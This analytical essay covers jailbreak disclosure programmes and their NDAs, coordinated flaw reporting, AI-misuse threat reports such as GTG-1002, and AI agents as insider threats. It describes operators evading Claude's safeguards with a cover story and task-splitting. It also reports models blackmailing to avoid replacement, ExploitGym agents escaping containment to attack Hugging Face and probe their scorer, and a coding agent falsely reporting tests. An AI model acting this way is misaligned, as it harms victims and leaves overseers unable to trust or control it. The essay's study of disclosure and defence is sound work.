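*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint piece from September 2025 by Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI, examines how far vulnerability disclosure could carry over to jailbreaks, termed safeguard bypasses in the piece. It suggests two kinds of programme, which Professional Security names as Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, the second of which offers rewards. Its principles draw partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

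According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should already have good basic security, and should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders to look for more. Otherwise it will spend time, and perhaps bounty money, on problems it could have found itself. Sorting through reports can take a lot of staff time even in a well-run programme, and a developer that cannot spare the staff may collect working jailbreaks and leave them unfixed.

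The programme also needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. This would answer much of Cattell's complaint about public red teaming. Staff also need to be able to track and reproduce reports, and unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation would help them do so.

The two agencies caution that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They leave several of the hardest questions for further research, including how public a programme should be, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used. Developers and researchers have since disagreed on these points.

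### Silence and confidentiality agreements

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from the company now called SpaceXAI. The company's bounty rules listed an email address for reporting model problems, so Barton-Cooper wrote to it and attached screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

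Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this and other cases in their August 2026 essay. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They also say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose security policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But the policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher who writes to that address cannot be sure that the safe harbour applies. Probing a model for harmful answers also breaks developers' usage rules.

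Researchers who get into a bounty programme usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA", and Anthropic forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Unlike an embargo, these agreements have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a participant whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model has no clear right to warn the rival. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the essay why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

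The developers also grade the reports, often against criteria that participants never see. In online discussion of OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, people complained that participants can't appeal when OpenAI rejects a report and still can't talk about it. This may keep some capable testers away, though a few forum comments are weak evidence of how many.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make these changes now:

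- NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other developers whose models have the same flaw.
- Developers should publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally offer an appeal to an independent expert.
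- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another, and publish how much they share.

In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would collect jailbreaks, grade them, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and impose a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and report how long each model took to fix.

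Most of the immediate changes would be a small burden on developers, and the rule on prompts and answers removes the main safety objection to shorter NDAs. The clearinghouse is riskier, because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal and would depend on money from the companies it graded. Both authors also have a stake in better treatment of outside testers, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that does. That doesn't weaken the quoted terms, which readers can judge for themselves.

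### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic treats jailbreaks very differently according to subject. It has one programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and another, opened when Fable 5 returned in July, for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare the two programmes' terms, and the information about the reward comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

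| | CBRN jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Required | None |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Allowed |

The CBRN programme began as an experiment. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard that the company had not yet released. The programme was invitation-only and then also covered cybersecurity. An NDA is easier to justify for an unreleased system because nobody outside the programme relies on it yet.

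Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than danger does. After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks openly, and nothing similar had happened with biology. The timing supports their explanation. But there is also a reasonable case for treating the subjects differently, because someone who learns how a model found a software flaw can often patch the software, while a city has no comparable way to protect its residents from a new pathogen. This justifies withholding the prompts and the answers, but not whether a jailbreak existed or how many weeks the fix took.

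Payment may also affect whether researchers agree to keep a flaw secret. A company that pays $35,000 can ask for secrecy in return, but unpaid researchers are unlikely to accept an NDA, because being able to publish is most of their reward.

Anthropic has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure and security community, according to SecurityWeek. Whether Anthropic extends the open terms to CBRN would be a good test of how much that appointment changes.

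### Why developers prefer privacy

The best reason for secrecy is that a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has blocked it. This supports an embargo until then, but developers have other reasons to want longer secrecy.

One possible reason a company doesn't answer a report is fear of lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that a company may avoid recording its models' risks because the record could later help people who sue it. On this view, leaving a report unanswered is safer than answering it and failing to act. This could explain SpaceXAI's silence, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an overworked safety team could also explain it.

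Developers also worry about regulators and competitors. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies think it will bring penalties, lawsuits or commercial harm. It wants to keep sharing separate from legally required reports of serious incidents, so that telling a rival about a jailbreak does not automatically mean telling the government. The suspension of Fable 5 a month later must have added to this worry. But if a government hears about jailbreaks only when companies choose to mention them, it will probably find out about the worst ones late.

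Google prefers people to use the feedback buttons inside its products because these capture details such as the model version and the user's context. Its safety teams need those details to diagnose the model's behaviour and retrain it (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*).

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the person reporting the flaw accessed the model, and where that person was. They also said that most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The other details matter because a model like Claude behaves differently in different modes and inside other companies' products.

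When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. The buttons suit someone who meets a single bad answer by chance, but a person with a universal jailbreak needs to explain a technique. Google could easily offer a form that collects the technique and the technical details.

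### Reporting once to everyone

Longpre and Appel (2025) made the broader case for outside researchers reporting flaws in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a March 2025 summary of a paper with 34 authors. Developers test their own models and hire contractors to test them, but independent researchers find problems that neither group looked for. Many say nothing because they fear legal trouble or don't know whom to tell. Others tell only one developer, even though similar models often have the same flaw.

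Longpre and Appel propose a standard flaw report. It would identify the affected system and explain how to reproduce the flaw, as in a vulnerability report, and would add how often the bad output appears, which alignment evaluations measure. The safe harbour they propose is stronger than Anthropic's, because a developer would refrain from legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke the testing rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected, set the embargo, rule on requests for more time and eventually inform the public.

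Some of the same people released FLARE-AI, a tool for the reporting part of this plan, on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure. The nine include Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes, but the figure doesn't account for the NDAs in their jailbreak bounties. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, which a developer needs to know before deciding what to fix first.

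FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and accepts no report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other reporters fill in between six and about 30 fields. The tool turns their answers into a machine-readable file and suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. It keeps no copy, so there is no central store of reports that someone could steal.

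Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more without their tool, FLARE-AI. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, but a reporter could download the report file and send it by hand.

The connection to CERT/CC could be the tool's most useful part. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go into the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws, where specialists review them and can arrange disclosure among the affected companies. The specialists can also assign CVE numbers, which will suit a flaw in an AI product's code better than a jailbreak. Neither the university nor the tool's makers give figures for reports received or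 flaws fixed. The design is sensible, but there is little evidence so far that it works, and Longpre and colleagues list measuring its effect on reporting as future work.

### Sharing between rivals

Developers can also warn one another directly. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities. The six companies taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that receives a jailbreak this way may use it for purposes such as improving safeguards or testing its own models, but not to gain a commercial advantage.

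Outsiders have found it hard to tell what this achieves. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of a scorecard on AI companies, called the details of the agreement's use unclear. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that sharing collections of jailbreaks had helped members improve their safeguards. It did not say how many they had shared, how quickly, or which safeguards had changed.

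Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders can't see confidential exchanges. Publishing the number of jailbreaks shared each quarter and the median time to a fix would resolve most of the doubt without helping attackers.

Membership is a more serious limit. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek are not among the six companies, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's search. Even if the six shared everything they know, some of the models that are easiest to break might not be fixed. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers, which makes sense, although a member may hesitate to give working jailbreaks to a company that ignores messages sent to its safety inbox.

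### When there is no patch

All of these arrangements rely on somebody eventually fixing the flaw, but an alignment flaw may have no fix. Suppose researchers find that in 3% of jobs, a popular coding agent claims to have run tests it never ran. The developer has no filter that reliably catches this, and retraining could take six months or fail.

An embargo would mostly protect the developer's sales and would leave the agent's customers worse off. A company that gives the agent 10,000 jobs a month would receive about 300 false claims a month, or 1,800 in six months. If the company knew about the flaw, it could have an ordinary program run the tests, at little cost. Attackers would gain much less from knowing, because they can't choose when the agent makes a false claim.

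A short delay is still reasonable, because the developer might show that the researchers had misread the logs, and a false alarm would also hurt customers. Two or three weeks should usually be enough to check this, and if both sides agree at the start when the delay will end, the developer cannot keep extending it.

More secrecy makes sense if an outsider can trigger the behaviour. If the agent hides failures whenever a file contains a certain phrase, for example, a dishonest supplier could put that phrase in its code. The researchers could then publish that the agent hides failures and how often, but withhold the phrase, since customers can add their own checks without knowing it.

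Researchers may also want to withhold some of their test cases, even from the developer. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test. A developer that has every prompt could train the model to pass those prompts and change little else. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the vendor gets all the details because it needs them to write a patch. For a flaw in a model, researchers might instead give the developer half of the cases and keep the rest to check whether retraining worked.

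Developers already publish research on some flaws they cannot fix, such as Astra's ability to sandbag and the persistent backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. In both cases, the organisation that did the research chose what to reveal. An outside tester bound by OpenAI's NDA may not have that choice. The agreement covers all findings, so if a tester looking for a biology jailbreak noticed the model lying about its work, that would be covered too.

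## What do defenders expect from a report on AI misuse?

A developer that catches someone misusing its model may know things that could help the next victim, even though it often has no single flaw to disclose. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the people it bans, and Anthropic now does the same. Security teams read these reports as threat intelligence, information that helps an organisation prevent or detect attacks.

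### Indicators, methods and attribution

NIST (2017) defines indicators as technical traces which suggest that an attack is coming, under way or already over. Suppose a criminal group copies stolen files to an internet address. A hospital that learns the address can block it and search its old logs for it in one afternoon. If the address appears in those logs, the group may already have been inside the hospital's network.

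NIST lists the attackers' methods separately, as tactics, techniques and procedures. For example, the same group might phone the help desk and pose as a doctor who has forgotten a password. To defend against this, the hospital has to change how it resets passwords and train the people who answer the phone, which takes more work than blocking an address but protects it for longer. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* presents the security architect David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks traces partly by how much it hurts attackers when defenders act on them. Attackers can easily change an address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), but changing how they work is hard.

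Attribution means saying who was responsible. The evidence is usually indirect, so analysts say how confident they are, often with a word such as "low", "moderate" or "high". Attribution helps a hospital judge whether it is a likely target, even if it doesn't care which government employs a group. For example, a group that steals drone designs probably has little interest in patient records.

A report also has to give its readers something they can act on. Wagner, Mahbub and colleagues (2019) suggest that the biggest challenge for most practitioners may be working out how to use the intelligence they receive.

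### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified organisations and worked with the authorities.

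The operators had built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

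Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not say what it counted as a unit of work. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the software. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the software and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without the model.

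Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. People spent only a few minutes on the work, but they had to check Claude's results, so they may have contributed more than their share of the time suggests.

The numbers soon became garbled. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets. Within a day, Mike Bell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote a commentary for SC Media, *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, that quoted a speed of "thousands of requests per second". The current version of the report gives thousands of requests at the peak, at a rate of several operations a second.

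### The dispute over missing indicators

The report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques it described were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", and that the report held no actionable intelligence. The Stack quotes a specialist known as djnn, who listed what a threat report normally includes, such as domain names, file hashes, the tools used and recommendations. Djnn also asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

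Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public.

There can be good reasons not to publish the addresses of attackers' servers. For example, a published list shows the attackers which servers defenders know about. But a chemical manufacturer with no agreement to receive the addresses privately, and no warning from Anthropic, had no way to check whether GTG-1002 had been in its network. Publishing the addresses a few months later would have been a reasonable compromise, because old addresses are still useful for searching old logs.

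Beaumont's two complaints are also distinct. If existing tools already detect the techniques, a well-run security team needs no new detection rule, but it would still want indicators to check whether this particular group had got in before anyone was looking.

Safety researchers had less use for an internet address. They wanted evidence of what models can now do, and the report described an agent that had carried out most steps of real intrusions against real defences, after its operators used a cover story to get past its safeguards. Laboratory tests can't show that anybody would bother to do this. The researchers were also interested in the low success rate, which Bell put at roughly 10 to 17% of the targets. Bell pointed out that this could mean either that the defences worked or that the method had serious limits.

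Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the output was. Defenders could use the answers to anticipate the next attack, and safety researchers need them to estimate uplift, meaning what the model added to the tools the attackers already had. Anthropic could have answered some of her questions without exposing a victim, for example by giving the share of reported passwords that worked.

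Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so it had an interest too. Both companies' interests are a good reason to want the independent checks that Bell listed, such as statements from victims and confirmation by a government, but they are not evidence of whether the intrusions happened.

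### How strong was the attribution?

Anthropic's full report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving a confidence level or any reasons. The Stack and SC Media both quote the company as having "high confidence" in this. Klein later gave CyberScoop some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said other evidence could not be made public.

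The office hours are weak evidence, since they fit any employer in the same time zone and are easy to fake. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need the indicators to check it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they may have wanted publicity. Later cases make their choice look less strange, since people apparently use whichever tool is convenient, even when it is risky. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish reports on secret operations, although colleagues had Chinese models running locally.

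A later Anthropic case also weakens the case for inferring who is behind an operation from its choice of targets. In September 2026 the company described Chinese-speaking operators who had targeted roughly fifty organisations, including several governments. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one of those two was applying for a hacking job at a security company. Anthropic concluded from its recent cases that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

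### Anthropic's later reports

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) published more about GTG-1002 the following June in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, but dozens of accounts that posed only a medium risk had each used a comparable number. The group stood out because its software let the model chain the techniques together, and ATT&CK had no entry for that at the time. The paper met part of djnn's request, but nearly seven months late.

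Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is much closer to what defenders had asked for. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and many of them come with indicators, such as the internet addresses, domains and accounts the attackers used. It also distinguishes more degrees of confidence in its attributions. For example, Anthropic says its attribution of one espionage group is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. In another case, it names a French advertising agency as the operator but says it could not confirm who the clients were.

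The Russian case also shows the limits of indicators. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it evaded them. A file hash from such a group may be out of date within hours. Bianco's pyramid ranked hashes as the easiest traces to replace, and automation makes replacing them even easier.

The most useful advice in Anthropic's report may be that organisations should protect their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, as carefully as any other credentials for live systems. Several groups stole keys and ran their attacks on the victims' accounts, and one hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A company can act on this advice the same day by searching its public code for keys and replacing any it finds.

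Anthropic says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and the cases suggest what each might mean. For speed, one intruder went from a single stolen token to full access to a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, one French-speaking hacktivist pursued 42 organisations and got into at least 14. For depth, the Russian group spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system.

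These figures describe what attackers did with AI. They don't measure uplift, which Anthropic defines as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, because nobody observed the same attackers working without it. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would recently have required many skilled people is an expert's estimate, like Klein's team of ten. It is probably right that AI helped the attackers, but it doesn't give a security team a number to plan with.

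### OpenAI's report on influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, offers another model, covering who was behind each of two campaigns, what they did and what effect it had. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that a Russian group appears to have run a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. An Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

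OpenAI learned most of what it knows about the Russian group from reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write to their superiors. These reports discussed wages, hiring and firing. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to make the campaign's content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

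Defenders can learn about Russian activity from the report, but it is poor evidence of uplift because much of the campaign could have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the report exposed activity that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A newspaper editor in Bolivia can act on the report by checking whether their newspaper has ever quoted the Social Research Center.

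OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Most campaigns it finds score 1 or 2. It gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, partly because false stories had drawn fact-checks and official denials. For example, the Bolivian government denied a story, based on a faked recording, about cutting off La Paz's water. Readers can look up such denials, but outsiders can't check the claims about GTG-1002's victims because the victims are unnamed.

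The scale measures how far a story travels, not how many people believe it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. A government that denied every rumour might also make the campaigns against it look more successful than they were.

OpenAI was careful about attribution. It named no Russian agency, though it said the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. It thought the Iranian campaign resembled the work of a company for hire, but did not name the company.

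### What a developer can see

Developers and security firms see different parts of the same attack.

| Evidence | AI developer | Security firm |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker asked a model to do | Yes, on its own service | Rarely |
| Requests the model refused | Yes | No |
| The attacker's account and working hours | Yes, unless the account is stolen | Only from traces left in victims' systems |
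| Use of another company's model, or of an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer | Only if the attacker mentions it | Usually by inference |
| Malware and traffic in a victim's network | Only what passes through the model | Yes, for its clients |
| Harm to victims | Mostly from attackers' own claims | Yes, for its clients |

In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a group it believed was linked to China. The Stack quotes the firm as concluding with a high degree of confidence that the group used language models, though it admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove this. Volexity had to infer it from the pace and variety of the attacks and from some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had the opposite problem with GTG-1002. It could read the prompts but could see little of what happened to the victims beyond what passed through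 Claude.

Only the developer sees refusals, and they are easy to misread. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found matching posts online, most with almost no views.

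The safeguard worked as intended, but the campaign went ahead without the model. If the user had not come back with the progress report, OpenAI might have recorded a refusal and assumed that it had prevented the campaign.

Developers often have to rely on what criminals write about themselves. OpenAI estimated from the messages of scammers running one romance scam that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

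It helps to combine an AI company's findings with those of outside researchers. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on a way of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic identified the same method in a Russian espionage case it investigated. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from an outside research group, All Eyes on Wagner.

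### What the published cases leave out

Reports of real misuse give discussions of safety evidence from actual events. The GTG-1002 case showed that a cover story could fool the version of the model in use at the time, which the developer might otherwise have debated for years. But the published cases are a poor basis for estimating how much misuse there is.

Reports on AI misuse include only what a developer detected on its own service and chose to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Companies may also choose cases that suit them. One of the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's report is distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* lists some of the Chinese labs that Anthropic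 accuses of distillation, which are its competitors. US security agencies made a similar accusation that week, so the charge doesn't rest on Anthropic alone. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covered interference in a debate to which OpenAI is a party.

Trends in misuse are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at detecting serious misuse but not petty misuse, the share would rise even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify and counted each account as one actor, although one operator in the September report used 29 accounts.

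An absence of cases is even weaker evidence. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and mentions the safeguards that limit their use for such work. The safeguards may well be part of the reason, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, because of the release date and the suspension. Only trusted users had access to Mythos 5, and misuse that began in a Fable 5 session might be counted under its fallback, Opus 4.8.

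How much the zero means also depends on how many operations Anthropic catches. Suppose it catches one in ten, and each has the same chance of detection. If there had been 28 operations, the chance of catching none would be

0.9^28 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

If Anthropic caught one in ten operations, finding none would be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with as many as 28 having taken place. If it caught half, finding none would be consistent with no more than four. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either. It could get a rough estimate by having testers run imitation attacks from ordinary accounts and counting how many its investigators noticed.

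Threat intelligence also favours named adversaries. Anthropic numbers each group, and a numbered group with a nationality and a list of victims makes a better case study than a thousand unconnected people who each get a little help with a fraud, though together those people might do more damage. Guru and colleagues partly allow for this by adding the components of their risk score instead of multiplying them, so an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a self-spreading attack program would still get a score despite having no harmful intent. But their study includes only accounts that Anthropic had banned, so an agent that broke into a company's systems without being told to might never appear in the data.

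## What if the model itself is the intruder?

When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and nobody told it to, there is no criminal to ban or track. The closest concept security teams have is the insider threat. An insider is someone the organisation trusts with access, such as a payroll clerk who can see everyone's salary because the job requires it. If the clerk sells those records, the firewall doesn't help, because the clerk has a valid password and a reason to be logged in. A company that lets an AI agent read its email and change its files has given the agent similar access.

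### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic itself compared models to insider threats in a June 2025 study, "Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats". *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes how the researchers put a model in a fictional scenario with access to an invented company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails implied that an employee was about to replace the model and was having an affair, which the model could threaten to reveal.

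The researchers tested 16 models. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, leading models from the major developers resorted to blackmail 65% to 96% of the time when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goals. Some models also leaked defence blueprints. In another scenario, an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the models often let the emergency go unreported. The researchers called this scenario "highly improbable".

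These rates come from scenarios designed to leave the model few other options, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. Much of the coverage still led with the highest figure, as Nolan (2025) did in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Willison treated the story more lightly in *Agentic Misalignment*, calling the blackmail one of the "most entertaining details" in an earlier Anthropic document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave little weight to staged demonstrations and relied more on actual incidents when it assessed the risk from AI companies' own agents in early 2026. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish them.

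Later models do much better on the original tests. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Anthropic blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. It also found that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma cut the rate to zero. But according to a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic had withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the scenarios on several companies' models and got mostly refusals. It concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

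Anthropic has since looked for failures in more ordinary simulated work. It found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These actions are much closer to what dishonest employees do than the blackmail was.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do.

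METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators base their statements about what an agent wanted or believed on the reasoning it wrote down.

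The agents didn't need to break into Hugging Face, even to cheat. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held back from using this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would inspect their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the answers would have passed. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

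OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' work, so the motives overlapped. It labelled scorer information as the main motive about twice as often as the other, though nobody checked the labels in detail. The difference matters for defence because hiding the answers would not have removed the motive for an agent trying to find out how it would be graded.

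Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to the fuller web version from Redwood Research, one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Hugging Face noticed it first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

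### Two explanations and two repairs

Security investigators look for the weak point and ask who needs to be told. Moussouris published this kind of analysis in Luta Security's *OpenFace* on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenFace* observes that a single vulnerable piece of software stood between the agents and the internet. Moussouris wants containment that matches the ability being tested, monitoring that lets the developer catch an escape before the victim does, and a legal duty to notify everyone affected. Moussouris also warns against responding by tightening the safeguards on public models. During the attack, safeguards on leading models blocked requests for help from Hugging Face's staff, who instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

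Other practitioners agreed that the weakness was familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring credentials and isolating any system that runs untrusted code, and says only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. Andrew Chipman of the security company ProCircular says in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* that the test environment should have been physically separate from the internet. OpenAI is making similar security repairs by closing network routes, putting agents in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network limits, and building a way to stop one kind of test everywhere at once.

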